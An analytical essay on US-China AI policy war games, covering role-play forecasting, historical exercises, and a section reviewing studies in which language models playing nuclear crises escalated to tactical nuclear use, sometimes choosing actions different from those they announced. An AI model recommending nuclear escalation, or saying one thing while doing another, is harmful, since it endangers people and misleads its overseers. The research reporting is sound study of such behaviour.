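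According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually damaged trust between countries and disrupted agreements. Gruetzemacher later told Axios that conditions in the race are "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States". That sensitivity is believable, but the direction of the effect may partly reflect the players' politics. The same people have to play both presidents, and even Americans found it hard to switch quickly from one party to the other. They also varied widely in how they portrayed a Republican president. Using new players after each election would probably make the reversal more convincing.

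Policy can also reverse without an election, as it did when the Trump administration reversed its own policy on chip sales to China during 2025. The AI Futures exercise can reproduce this more naturally because the president is a separate player. The president can make a private bargain with Beijing that surprises the chief of staff, who then has to deal with the consequences.

Abraham and colleagues' model cannot represent such a surprise. It treats each country as a single player with settled preferences, and gives both the same chance of winning when they choose the same pace, so it leaves out America's lead in chips and any decision to give part of that lead away. The assumption of a single, consistent player matters most in the version with many rounds. In one strategy that can sustain cooperation, both countries hold back until one accelerates, after which both race permanently. Each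 has to expect the other to keep holding back until AGI arrives, which could take several US presidencies. If one president accelerated, the race would continue even if the next president wanted to stop.

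## What experiments and past exercises show about the worth of war games

In a small set of tests, people playing roles predicted the outcomes of real disputes better than experts did. But governments have often failed to use what they learned from their own exercises. American officials played a game in which bombing failed in Vietnam months before they ordered it, and they rehearsed a pandemic a few months before one began. AI systems can now play a scenario thousands of times, but their choices depend heavily on the game's rules and instructions.

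### Changing one fact at a time

Any single war game might have ended differently with another team or umpire, so some researchers give many teams the same scenario and change only one or two facts. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) did this with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team played the cabinet of an invented nuclear power in a territorial dispute with an equally strong rival. The researchers randomly gave each team the ability to hack the rival's nuclear command system, a weakness in its own system, both, or neither.

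In the games, teams that could hack their rival took the biggest risks, because they became confident enough to attack its nuclear forces and put their own on alert. The games gave little support to many scholars' prediction that a country with a vulnerable command system would be tempted to strike first out of fear. Vulnerable teams were more inclined to let lower commanders or machines launch weapons, which makes an accidental war more likely.

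Teams were randomly assigned their facts, so the differences probably don't come from who was playing. But there were only 115 teams, or about 29 in each of the four conditions if they were split evenly. If 30 per cent of teams in one condition and 40 per cent in another made the same choice, the difference could easily be a coincidence. The gap would have to be about 25 percentage points to stand out clearly. Schneider's *International Crisis Stability War Game*, the archive entry for the game, describes it as one-sided, with no adjudication, so no live opponent tested the teams' choices.

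### Can role-players predict real decisions?

Players' choices are useful for forecasting only if they resemble the choices of real decision-makers. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, tested this with six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise, including a nurses' strike, a pay dispute in American football and an investment decision at British Steel. Some participants acted out the dispute, and Green used their final decision as a forecast. Others read the same description and predicted what would happen. He also asked 21 game theorists for forecasts.

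The role-players were right 64 per cent of the time, the game theorists 37 per cent, and the people using their own judgement 28 per cent. Green then wondered whether his choice of conflicts had put game theorists at a disadvantage, so he added three of the kinds they preferred. In *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (2004), which covers eight conflicts, students playing roles got 62 per cent right. The game theorists got 31 per cent, no better than students who used unaided judgement. In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (2012), Armstrong argued that biases in the first study's design had if anything favoured the game theorists. He was not neutral, since three of the six conflicts came from his own earlier research.

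Eight conflicts are too few to be conclusive, and all of them were disputes between known parties with a decision imminent. With a good briefing, role-players might well predict how Beijing would respond to a new chip ban. But there is no evidence in these experiments that they could foresee an American president loosening the ban three years later if they had been briefed that it would stay in force.

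Decision-makers also have to believe a correct forecast for it to be useful. In 1999 the managers of Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, played the parts of their competitors before the government split up the state generator. The behaviour in the role-play seemed so unreasonable to the managers that they ignored it. One of them later told Green that the role-play had been accurate, and that ignoring it had cost the company money.

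### Experts and language models in a US-China crisis

Experts are expensive and hard to assemble, so researchers have tried replacing them with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with three OpenAI models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. These models are long out of date, but the study is still useful because it included so many experts.

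In the scenario, set in 2026, a swarm of Chinese militia boats confronts an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. Players advise the president on how to respond and on the rules for using a new AI weapon. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training. Before the second move, the president uses the weapon whatever the players have advised, and it misfires and causes Chinese casualties. The researchers also randomly varied whether China then tries to escalate or to preserve the status quo.

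In this override, the players' own government does something halfway through the game that they may have advised against, and they have to deal with the consequences. The override is a small version of what the White House scenarios of 2022 lacked.

Of the three variables, only China's posture detectably changed the experts' decisions. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each played both moves 80 times in each set-up, writing the discussion for a whole team of six. The decisions of GPT-4 and GPT-4o also changed detectably only with China's posture, while those of GPT-3.5 changed with the crew's training as well. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models were no closer to human play on this measure.

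The simulated advisers hardly ever disagreed with each other. Their decisions did not change significantly even when the researchers described every member of a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath. Longer simulated discussions, however, led to more aggressive choices. A sponsor who used these models to represent a divided cabinet would have got six advisers with the same outlook.

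George Mason University ran a related game in December 2023, adapted from one written at Stanford. A human team and GPT-4 each played a committee of American deputies, and a third group played China against both. In *Artificial Instinct*, Jaffer and Jones (2024) found GPT-4 more cautious than the human team. The humans threatened force, imposed wider sanctions and used offensive cyber operations, while GPT-4 preferred high-level diplomacy. China's players backed down against the humans but attacked two groups of Taiwanese islands when playing GPT-4, in preparation for an invasion.

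This was one game, and the Americans playing China were not fully separated from the human team's meetings, so it is weak evidence that caution invites attack. But together with Lamparth and colleagues' results, it suggests that it is a mistake to describe even a single model as generally hawkish or dovish.

Newer models have the same problem. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, with groups of students in four exercises. One was about the US-China trade war and tensions over Taiwan. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round, depending on the model, and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so a random guess would match 17 to 33 per cent of the time.

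The fall may be partly due to how the test was run. The students heard and discussed the results of the first round before they chose again. The prompt that Solopova and colleagues published asks the model to decide both rounds, for every country, in one answer. A model prompted this way could not react to the results the students had heard.

### Where AI players' escalation comes from

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, which it did once.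 GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the game's rule for random accidents raised an already extreme choice to the maximum.

Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical weapons. It used them in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. However, the games with deadlines also had different stories, so Payne cannot fully separate the two effects.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute the models' escalation to their training data. Published work on nuclear strategy focuses on threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use the weapons. Officials express their doubts in private, so models can't learn from them. Panda and Reddie conclude that games between AI players provide evidence about AI, but very little about how people would behave.

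In September 2026 two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, offered a different explanation in the online magazine War on the Rocks. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a border dispute between two nuclear powers, both played by AI. The players set their own aims and could make any move they liked. They avoided war, although they made some demonstrations of nuclear weapons. The analysts then gave one side, Red, extra tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war. Finally the analysts ordered Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and this time the players used nuclear weapons.

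The order to Red is a plausible cause, because a player who must win has less reason to accept a draw. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their game also differed from Payne's in letting players invent moves, and they say they do not know which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, separately varying the goals and whether players can invent moves. These runs would be inexpensive and should come before anyone relies on either explanation.

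The largest recent test agrees with League and Dawson's first two versions. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, though threats were much more common.

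| Test | Form of play | Use of nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Many turns, a menu of actions, set goals | In 64 to 86 per cent of each model's games |
| League and Dawson, first two versions | Several turns, any move allowed, no set goals | Demonstrations only, in the first version |
| League and Dawson, third version | The same, but Red must settle the dispute on its terms | Yes |
| Jensen and colleagues | A single decision from a menu | Under 2 per cent of each model's answers |

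The number of turns explains part of the gap between the first row and the last. Payne's games lasted nearly 16 turns on average. A player with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at some point in 16 turns about 28 per cent of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁶). Length alone therefore cannot explain Payne's figures, and the goals, the opponents and the stories may also have contributed.

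Small changes can also alter a model's answer. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) varies only the language of a test in which a model takes over a crisis after nine scripted rounds and makes one decision. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Jensen and colleagues found that a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. For 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. They collected no answers from human experts, who might also disagree with each other or change their own answers a week later.

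More runs make an average more precise, but they do not remove a bias that every copy of the model shares. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale.

*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that escalation often stayed limited in runs with AI players, and that its author's tabletop exercises with people had similar results. Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence than many more runs of either one, but the same person designed both.

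### Could AI players widen the range of scenarios?

AI players could increase the number of scenarios that planners try. League and Dawson say an AI team can play hundreds of games in hours, while people would need months to play dozens. Designers are already using AI players to try politically awkward subjects. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) has them act out a dispute over Greenland, a subject few governments would want their own officials to spend a day on. In the game, one ally pressures another and can leave the alliance. The paper draws on more than 108,000 recorded actions.

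The models in Payne's games did not use the full range of actions available to them. Eight of the actions involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing. Selling H200 chips to China was also a concession to a rival, made in return for something else. An AI Blue team that behaved like Payne's models would be unlikely to make an unexpected move such as lifting the export controls.

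AI players also tend to carry existing policy forward. When Jensen and colleagues asked models for advice to China, a quarter of the answers they reviewed cited its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. That is reasonable, but a player who reasons from published policy will not anticipate a government abandoning it. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened before. In Solopova and colleagues' exercises, models and students agreed least in the Arctic one, which was about American pressure on Europe over Greenland. One exercise proves little, but the result is consistent with models having trouble when the United States departs from its usual conduct.

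AI may be more useful for writing scenarios than for playing them. Panda and Reddie recommend it for drafting scenarios and injects, and for finding inconsistencies before people play. In the George Mason game, GPT-4 suggested evacuation plans and a campaign against Chinese propaganda. The human team had thought of neither, and said afterwards that it would often have adopted such ideas if somebody had raised them. A current model asked for twenty ways US chip policy might change would almost certainly include a rollback, but somebody would still have to ask and then show officials the answer.

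The American armed forces are going ahead with AI players anyway. Wargaming Weekly's October 2026 article *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* listed both a Marine Corps tournament between people and AI and the Naval War College's first conference on AI in war games.

### The SIGMA games on Vietnam

Experiments can test whether players' choices are realistic, but finding out whether a government acts on those choices requires the historical record. From 1962 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff ran a series of games about Southeast Asia called SIGMA. The two games of 1964 tested a plan to bomb North Vietnam in gradual steps until it stopped supporting the communist insurgents in the South.

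The bombing plan failed in both games. In the April game, the team playing North Vietnam responded to the bombing by sending more help to the insurgents. Harold Ford, a CIA analyst who took part, warned the agency's director that many of the players had too readily assumed that bombing the North would weaken the insurgency.

Much more senior people played in the September game, including McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, and General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force. According to H. R. McMaster's history *Dereliction of Duty* (1997), by the end of the game the United States had sent more than ten divisions to the region and was considering an invasion of the North.

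In March 1965 President Johnson began sustained bombing of North Vietnam, and the first American combat troops landed in South Vietnam the same month. The bombing did not make Hanoi give up, and by 1968 the United States had more than half a million troops in the South.

The games were right on the main point, although Americans were playing the North Vietnamese and some intelligence analysts had reached the same view without a game. They did not settle what the United States should do. George Ball, the under secretary of state, argued in October 1964 that it should look for a political settlement. LeMay could conclude from the failure of gradual bombing that the Air Force should hit the North much harder from the start.

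Johnson won the November 1964 election and kept most of his senior advisers, so a change of administration cannot explain why the warning had so little effect. Bundy had watched the plan fail in the September game, but by February he was recommending sustained bombing. He and others feared the consequences of losing South Vietnam more than they trusted the game's result.

### Two rehearsals for a pandemic

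On January 13, 2017, a week before Donald Trump's first inauguration, about 30 members of his incoming team met their counterparts from the Obama administration for an exercise that the law on presidential transitions required. One scenario was a new strain of influenza that had already reached several large cities abroad. The outgoing officials warned of shortages of ventilators and antiviral drugs, and stressed that the federal government would need to coordinate the response.

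Nahal Toosi, Daniel Lippman and Dan Diamond reported for Politico in March 2020 that about two-thirds of Trump's representatives at the exercise had left the administration. In 2018 the White House had also broken up the National Security Council's office for pandemics, which Obama had set up after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Trump's officials said the expertise remained because they had merged the office's work into another, but nobody at that level still worked only on pandemics.

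The discussion lasted only a few hours and also covered other disasters, so it would be unfair to expect it to have prepared anybody for the coronavirus. It was mainly useful for introducing the new officials to people who had handled Ebola, and that benefit was lost as the officials left.

Crimson Contagion was a far bigger exercise, which the Department of Health and Human Services ran from January to August 2019 with other federal agencies, 12 states, and many hospitals and local health departments. In the scenario, travellers bring a new influenza virus from China, and the first American case appears in Chicago. The designers expected 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die.

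In March 2020, David Sanger and colleagues described the department's draft report in the New York Times. Federal agencies had argued over who was in charge. States did not know whom to ask for equipment, and cities made different decisions about closing schools. The report also found that the country could not quickly make enough protective equipment and medicines, and that the department lacked the money and clear authority to lead.

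Officials had at most a few months to fix the problems the exercise had found before the coronavirus arrived. The White House did issue an order in September 2019 on faster production of influenza vaccines. Most of the other problems remained in the spring of 2020, when states bid against each other for masks and ventilators. Robert Kadlec, who was responsible for the exercise, was still in his post, so in this case too the warning had not been lost in a handover. But he could not reorganise the government or increase his own budget.

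The exercise missed some important problems. It was about influenza, which laboratories and vaccine makers had long experience with, so it gave little warning of the faulty coronavirus tests that the government sent out in February 2020. It also concentrated on how agencies would carry out a national response, but in March 2020 Trump told state governors to try to get ventilators themselves. A scenario in which the president left much of the job to the states would have shown governors how much they were relying on Washington.

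President Biden restored the pandemic office in 2021, and Congress created a permanent one in the White House the following year. By the summer of 2025, after Trump's return, the permanent office had almost no staff. Each reorganisation could be defended on its own, but a lesson that depends on one office is lost when that office closes or loses its staff.

### The exercises people forget

These cases are famous because something similar later happened, which makes war games look better at predicting events than they are. Suppose organisers hold a thousand exercises, each about an event with a 1 per cent chance of happening in the next few years. About ten will appear to have predicted the future, even if the designers chose their subjects at random. Journalists will later write about those ten and ignore the rest.

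An exercise can also persuade a government to prepare for something that never happens. In June 2001 former senator Sam Nunn played the president in Dark Winter, a two-day exercise in which terrorists spread smallpox and the country runs short of vaccine. After the attacks of September 11 and the anthrax letters that autumn, the government bought enough vaccine for every American. It also planned to vaccinate about half a million health workers, but fewer than 40,000 took part, and a few developed heart inflammation. No smallpox attack has followed. The stockpile may have been a sensible precaution, and the exercise was one of several reasons for it. But anyone who cites Crimson Contagion as evidence of the value of war games has to consider Dark Winter as well.

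A war game can be useful even if its scenario never happens. *Play to prevent* (2025), published by the European Leadership Network, describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American war game that ended in nuclear war. The result shocked the participants and, according to the network, helped shift US policy away from the idea that a government could control nuclear escalation. Nobody can show that this prevented a war, but a game serves its purpose if it leads a player to change a bad plan, even if no later event proves it.

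A fair test of war games would start from a complete list of exercises, made before anyone knew what would happen, because outcomes affect which exercises get attention. Few people outside government would now be asking about the 2022 exercise, for example, if the export controls had survived. The test would also need a record of what each exercise recommended, whether the sponsor did it, and how similar problems turned out without an exercise. Classification makes such a list very hard to compile.

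### When the president is the scenario

In May and June 2024, the Brennan Center for Justice, a liberal-leaning law and policy institute at New York University, held five tabletop exercises about an authoritarian president taking office the following January. The 175 participants included former governors, members of Congress, cabinet officials and retired military officers from both parties. Some played the president and his appointees, while others played people who might resist or obey them, such as state officials, civil servants, military commanders and leaders of civic groups.

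The teams playing the administration dismissed career officials, directed investigations at opponents and used troops inside the United States. They usually had the advantage, because a president can act in a day while a court case takes months. Opponents could slow the president down and sometimes block a measure, particularly where state governments had powers of their own. Opponents did worst when they had not agreed beforehand who would do what.

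Trump returned to office in January 2025. On his first day he revived an order that makes it easier to dismiss career officials, and within a week he had removed more than a dozen inspectors general, who investigate misconduct in federal departments. In June he sent the National Guard to Los Angeles over the objection of California's governor. Courts stopped some of his measures and allowed others. His supporters regard these actions as lawful uses of presidential power and reject the claim that he is authoritarian.

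The resemblance took little foresight, because Trump had first issued the order on career officials in 2020, and he and his allies had said throughout the campaign what they wanted to do. Many participants were already worried about him, which may have affected how they played his side. The exercises are better evidence about the opposition's problems, such as slow courts and poor coordination, than about how far a president would go.

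The Brennan Center's exercises show that organisers can design a game about a change in the US government's own conduct. The players had to solve the problem of Washington departing from its earlier policies, so they could not assume that it would follow them. But the Brennan Center is a private organisation, and the administration that took office had no reason to adopt the lessons of its exercises. Only people outside that administration, such as state attorneys general preparing lawsuits, could use those lessons.

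## Which scenarios are left out, and why

Organisers neglect at least one other scenario more than a reversal of one's own policy. The table compares seven exercises. "Open" means that a decision or a roll of the dice could change the factor during play. "Advice" means that players could recommend a change but not make it. "Fixed" means that the organisers set the factor beforehand, "absent" means that it had no part in the scenario, and "unknown" means that the answer is not public.

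| Exercise | Own policy | President or other leader | Company interests | Allies | China's internal politics | AI acting on its own | Cooperation with China | Premise of a race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2022 | Fixed for chip controls, otherwise unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Fixed |
| Two Moonshots (RAND) | Advice | Absent | Fixed | Unknown | Fixed | Absent | Advice | Fixed |
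| Robot Insurgency (RAND) | Advice | Absent | Unknown | Unknown | Absent | Fixed | Advice | Absent |
| Lawmakers' Taiwan game (CSIS) | Fixed for export laws | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Absent | Absent | Absent | Fixed |
| FlowGPT (RAND Europe) | Open | Unknown | Fixed | Unknown | Absent | Absent | Unknown | Absent |
| Intelligence Rising | Open | Open | Open | Absent | Absent | Open | Open | Fixed |
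| AI Futures Project | Open | Open | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Open | Open | Fixed |

Most of the first row is unknown because Sullivan has disclosed little. He told The Verge that the scenarios assumed the chip controls would continue, and he told TIME that officials wanted to see how the race might unfold.

Players could change their own government's policy in three of the seven exercises. Neither China's internal politics nor the conduct of allies is known to have changed during play in any of the seven, and five began with the race already under way. The two games that gave players the most freedom, Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures exercise, were not designed for serving officials.

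Intelligence Rising's designers tried adding other actors in its early, unstructured version. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that teams with no advanced AI research of their own, and no authority over the companies doing it, had little to do and seldom changed the outcome. That may be true of most countries, but the Netherlands and Japan can influence the race without a leading AI company because they help decide whether China can buy chip-making machines.

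Even an open factor may go largely unexplored, as the lifting of US export controls apparently did in Intelligence Rising.

### What nobody in the room would think of

Thomas Schelling, an economist who later won a Nobel prize, gave one reason scenarios are left out in a 1987 essay on war games. He wrote that a person, however rigorous or imaginative, cannot "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". *Thomas Schelling* (2020), a post on the Conversable Economist blog, quotes the essay at length.

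Schelling meant this as an argument for playing games. He thought that analysts could in principle reach most of a game's conclusions at their desks, but that they could not surprise themselves. Another player, with different knowledge and goals, can make a move that the analyst would never have thought of.

When organisers fix a policy before a war game, they lose the chance to see players surprise one another by changing it. If officials in 2022 had to assume that the controls would continue, no player could have lifted them during the game.

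Schelling's point that planners cannot list what they have never thought of is also a weak excuse for this omission, because planners can take an assumption they have written down and suppose the opposite. The opposite was not far-fetched in this case. Sullivan told The Wire China that Trump had always had an instinct to like strong leaders and make deals with them. A planner who knew that, and knew how much Beijing disliked the controls, could have imagined a rollback. It is more likely that the officials never questioned the premise, or thought a rollback too unlikely to spend time on, than that they could not have thought of it.

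Others who worked on the subject seem to have had the same blind spot. When Trump let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 in 2025, people who had spent years on war games about supply chains treated the decision as anathema, according to Phenomenal World (2025). Some of them may have hated the decision even though they expected it.

Groups of similar people are likely to miss similar scenarios. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that their three facilitators resemble each other in age, gender and academic affiliation, and that facilitators recruit new ones through their professional networks. Their players also tended to reject suggested futures in which a single company becomes rich enough to dominate the world. The facilitators thought this might be a failure of imagination, and pointed to the power of the East India Company in the eighteenth century.

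### Too many combinations

If each of the table's eight factors had only two settings, there would be 256 combinations. The 43 games of Intelligence Rising took almost 200 hours, so playing every combination once at that rate would take about 1,200 hours. An abbreviated version lasts about three hours, according to Axios, but playing every combination would still take about 768 hours. Full-scale war games lasting several days can take a year or more to plan.

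Instead of playing every combination, organisers could play one game with all eight factors at their usual settings, then eight more that each change a single factor. At the usual length, those nine games would take about 42 hours. They would miss some interactions, such as what happens if Washington and the Dutch loosen their controls at the same time, but they would include a reversal of US policy. Lack of time is a good reason to leave out most combinations, but not the failure of a policy on which the rest of the plan depends.

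Some scenario writers reduce the number of scenarios by morphological analysis. They list the main uncertainties and the possible values of each, then discard combinations that contradict themselves. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) used this method with expert consultation in *Advanced AI* to arrive at five scenarios, including one type in which AI capabilities plateau. An analyst using it in 2022 might reasonably have discarded the H200 decision, because a government that calls China its main rival in AI and also lets it buy powerful AI chips looks like a contradiction.

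### Sponsors, careers and leaks

Sponsors of war games usually want to know whether a plan will work, which takes for granted that the government will carry it out. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends such an exercise. Its players would work out when and how Washington should step in to keep China from building AGI. That is a sensible question, but the players would start with a government determined to hold China back and would be unlikely to consider one that had decided to sell it chips.

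Sullivan convened the 2022 exercise and had helped build the controls, so he would more naturally have asked how they would affect the race than what would happen if somebody dismantled them. This is an inference from his position, since he has not described the question he gave the organisers.

Officials may also dislike games in which they have to repudiate their own work. There is no direct evidence that this happened in 2022, and some evidence suggests that games make such repudiation easier. Schelling argued that people in a game can try policies they would not yet want to propose seriously. A player cast as a foreign leader or a civilian can also criticise his own government "with substantial impunity". The European officials in the FlowGPT exercise accepted a scenario in which their government had funded the company at fault.

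Reluctance probably matters more when a scenario is proposed than when it is played. An official who plays a president lifting the controls is following instructions, but whoever proposes the scenario has to tell the national security adviser, in a signed memo, that his main technology policy may not last. Employees of the American armoured-vehicle maker FMC kept quiet about their chief executive's merger for much the same reason.

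Fear of leaks could have had a similar effect, though again no participant has said that it did. In 2022 American officials were trying to persuade Japan and the Netherlands to give up sales to China. A leaked paper about the US dropping its own export controls would have given both governments a reason to wait. Republicans could also have accused White House staff of working on the election, because the most likely version of the scenario involved a Republican president. Secrecy reduces the risk of leaks but does not remove it. The New York Times obtained the draft report on Crimson Contagion, the government's 2019 pandemic exercise, while the administration was struggling with a real pandemic.

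### Americans as China's leaders

In most of these exercises, Americans or Europeans decide what China does. Players of Intelligence Rising were much more comfortable in Western roles than in Chinese ones, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that confident players' portrayals were not necessarily more accurate. Someone who has read many Western articles about Beijing may play its leaders fluently but inaccurately.

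The H200 sales show how hard it is to play China's leader. Sullivan told The Verge that China's main constraint was chips and that selling it the H200 was "just a gift". An American who played Xi Jinping with that view would probably have bought the chips at once. The real Chinese government kept most of them out of the mainland, apparently because it cared more about building its own industry. A game in which Washington lifted the controls could therefore have got the American decision right and China's response wrong.

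Games that give China a single team also leave out disagreements within China. Alibaba and Tencent wanted H200 chips, but Chinese officials resisted them. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* describes Chinese AI companies as fierce competitors with different businesses. MiniMax earns about 70 per cent of its revenue by selling access to its models abroad, while Zhipu earns more than 60 per cent from setting up AI for businesses. Alibaba gives away its Qwen models to attract cloud customers, and DeepSeek does the same with its own to attract researchers. Intelligence Rising provides separate teams for the Chinese government and a Chinese company, but the players usually merge them.

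RAND's Two Moonshots makes China's $200 billion programme part of the scenario, so nobody has to guess what Beijing would decide. This saves time, but the players cannot discover that Beijing has changed its mind or that its ministries and companies are pursuing different goals.

### Is there a race at all?

Several writers think the premise of a race is wrong. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* criticises the Trump administration for treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner, and argues that neither country can achieve true dominance. The Cipher Brief article similarly argues that no single threshold gives a country a decisive advantage, and that the economic benefits go to whoever spreads AI through the economy first. On this view, China is competing mainly on price and quantity, and is probably winning. Users have downloaded Qwen models more than 700 million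 times.

These download figures show that China is good at spreading AI, but it could still be trying to build the most powerful systems.

Spending is better evidence of whether China is sprinting towards AGI. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI in three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. The Chinese programme in Two Moonshots would be about eleven times Alibaba's yearly average, but less than a third of the four American companies' planned total. The budgets of China's largest companies do not yet suggest a sprint, although the shortage of chips also limits what they can usefully buy.

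CNAS takes a middle position. Stokes considers four interpretations of China's AI policy and concludes that the truth is a messy mixture of them. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it does not guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and may never do so.

The strongest reason to take a race seriously is that AI could speed up AI research. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that if the best AI also makes the fastest improvements in AI, the leader's advantage can only grow. The race would then have something close to a finish line, even if nobody could say exactly where it was. Sullivan told CNN's *Amanpour* (2026) that the heads of major American AI laboratories are among those who believe the world is already in this position. They know the technology well, but they also benefit when governments share that belief.

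In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, former Pentagon official Mark Beall distinguishes the competition with China for economic and military supremacy from humanity's race against time to deal with superintelligence. He warns that confusing the two "invites catastrophe". In most of these games, a team can win the first contest and still lose the second, as the players in Paris found when one of them deployed an AI that killed everyone.

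The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces how a general concern about the misuse of AI in 2021 and 2022 became a concern about China in particular, and then led to the controls of October 2022. If this is right, the White House ran its exercise while officials were settling on the view that they were in a race. Some of them might still have been willing to question that view, but an exercise designed to see how the race would unfold gave them little opportunity to do so.

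### What written scenarios add

An essay can cover more scenarios than a war game, which has to assemble a cabinet of players for each one. Sullivan and Feldman describe eight possible worlds in Foreign Affairs, and China is racing in only four of them. In the other four it concentrates on spreading and using AI, perhaps expecting to copy American breakthroughs later. Their essay therefore leaves open whether China is racing, which the exercise Sullivan convened in 2022 took for granted.

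American policy is a response to these worlds, not one of the three questions that define them. Sullivan and his co-author suggest that export controls would be less useful if AI progress levels off, rivals can easily copy breakthroughs and China is racing. In extreme cases, the controls might even harm the American effort to spread its own technology. If China can make good enough chips itself, they call chip controls "essentially useless". So Sullivan has helped describe conditions in which rolling back controls could be reasonable, although he thinks the H200 decision was a serious mistake.

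In each of Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds, Washington chooses the policy that suits its circumstances. None of the worlds has it loosening the controls in a dangerous race because a company has lobbied for it, the Treasury wants the revenue or the president wants a deal. Sullivan and Feldman do say that the private sector's incentives may conflict with the country's interests. They would have had sixteen worlds if they had also asked whether Washington would follow their advice.

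CNAS does not vary US policy either. Stokes assumes that AGI exists or is imminent, and divides the future into four phases:

- both countries are pursuing AGI
- one is about to reach it
- one has it and the other does not
- both have it.

Stokes also examines five ways in which AGI could shift power between the two countries, including economic growth, new weapons and loss of control. Washington has choices to make in every phase. The report advises it to keep American technology from helping China's AI development, but has no separate phase in which Washington does the opposite. CNAS published the report eight months after Trump approved the H200 sales, so Stokes must have known this was possible. He was writing advice, which tends to describe what a government should do.

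*How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, comes somewhat closer. Brandt and Segal asked foreign policy experts about four possible worlds, and considered both AI's capabilities and the rules and institutions that could grow up around it. American decisions would be only one of many influences on those institutions.

Of the scenario sets, Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* treats chip policy most directly. It presents two scenarios for 2028. In the first, American policymakers have tightened export controls further, and the United States has defended its lead in computing power. Including US policy in the scenario is an improvement on leaving it in the background. But Anthropic has a stake in the policy because it competes with Chinese developers, and it says the controls have been incredibly successful, so its scenarios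 also serve as an argument for keeping them.

Nvidia would have some support. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argues that strict controls may fail to hold China back while shutting American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. The article relies on a claim that AI progress has levelled off, which later progress has made out of date, but its commercial argument does not depend entirely on that claim. A planner should be able to write a rollback as something a reasonable president might choose, because officials can easily dismiss a scenario in which only a fool would lift the controls.

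### In defence of holding policy fixed

Planners can have a good reason to assume that US policy will continue, because holding it fixed isolates China's response. Suppose they want to know how China would respond to chip controls. If the US team lifts the controls halfway through the game and the China team then changes course, the planners cannot tell what China would have done had the controls stayed in place.

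The result is a conditional finding, such as "if the controls stay in force, China will probably build up its own chip industry". A later rollback of the controls does not make this false, so the 2022 exercise may have been sound, and its conclusions about how China would behave under the controls may still be useful. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* handles its main condition well by stating at the start that it covers a world without international coordination to prevent dangerous AI.

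A conditional finding becomes misleading when somebody uses it as a forecast. Suppose an exercise suggests that a plan has an 80 per cent chance of success if the controls stay. If Washington lifts them, the chance is only 30 per cent. With a 15 per cent chance of a rollback, the plan's overall chance of success is

0.85 × 80 + 0.15 × 30 = 72.5 per cent.

With an even chance of a rollback, it falls to 55 per cent. The exercise provides only the 80 per cent figure. Officials who write the plan have to estimate the other numbers, and they cannot do so if they have forgotten that the 80 per cent was conditional. That condition is easily lost when a long report is cut to a one-page summary for a cabinet secretary.

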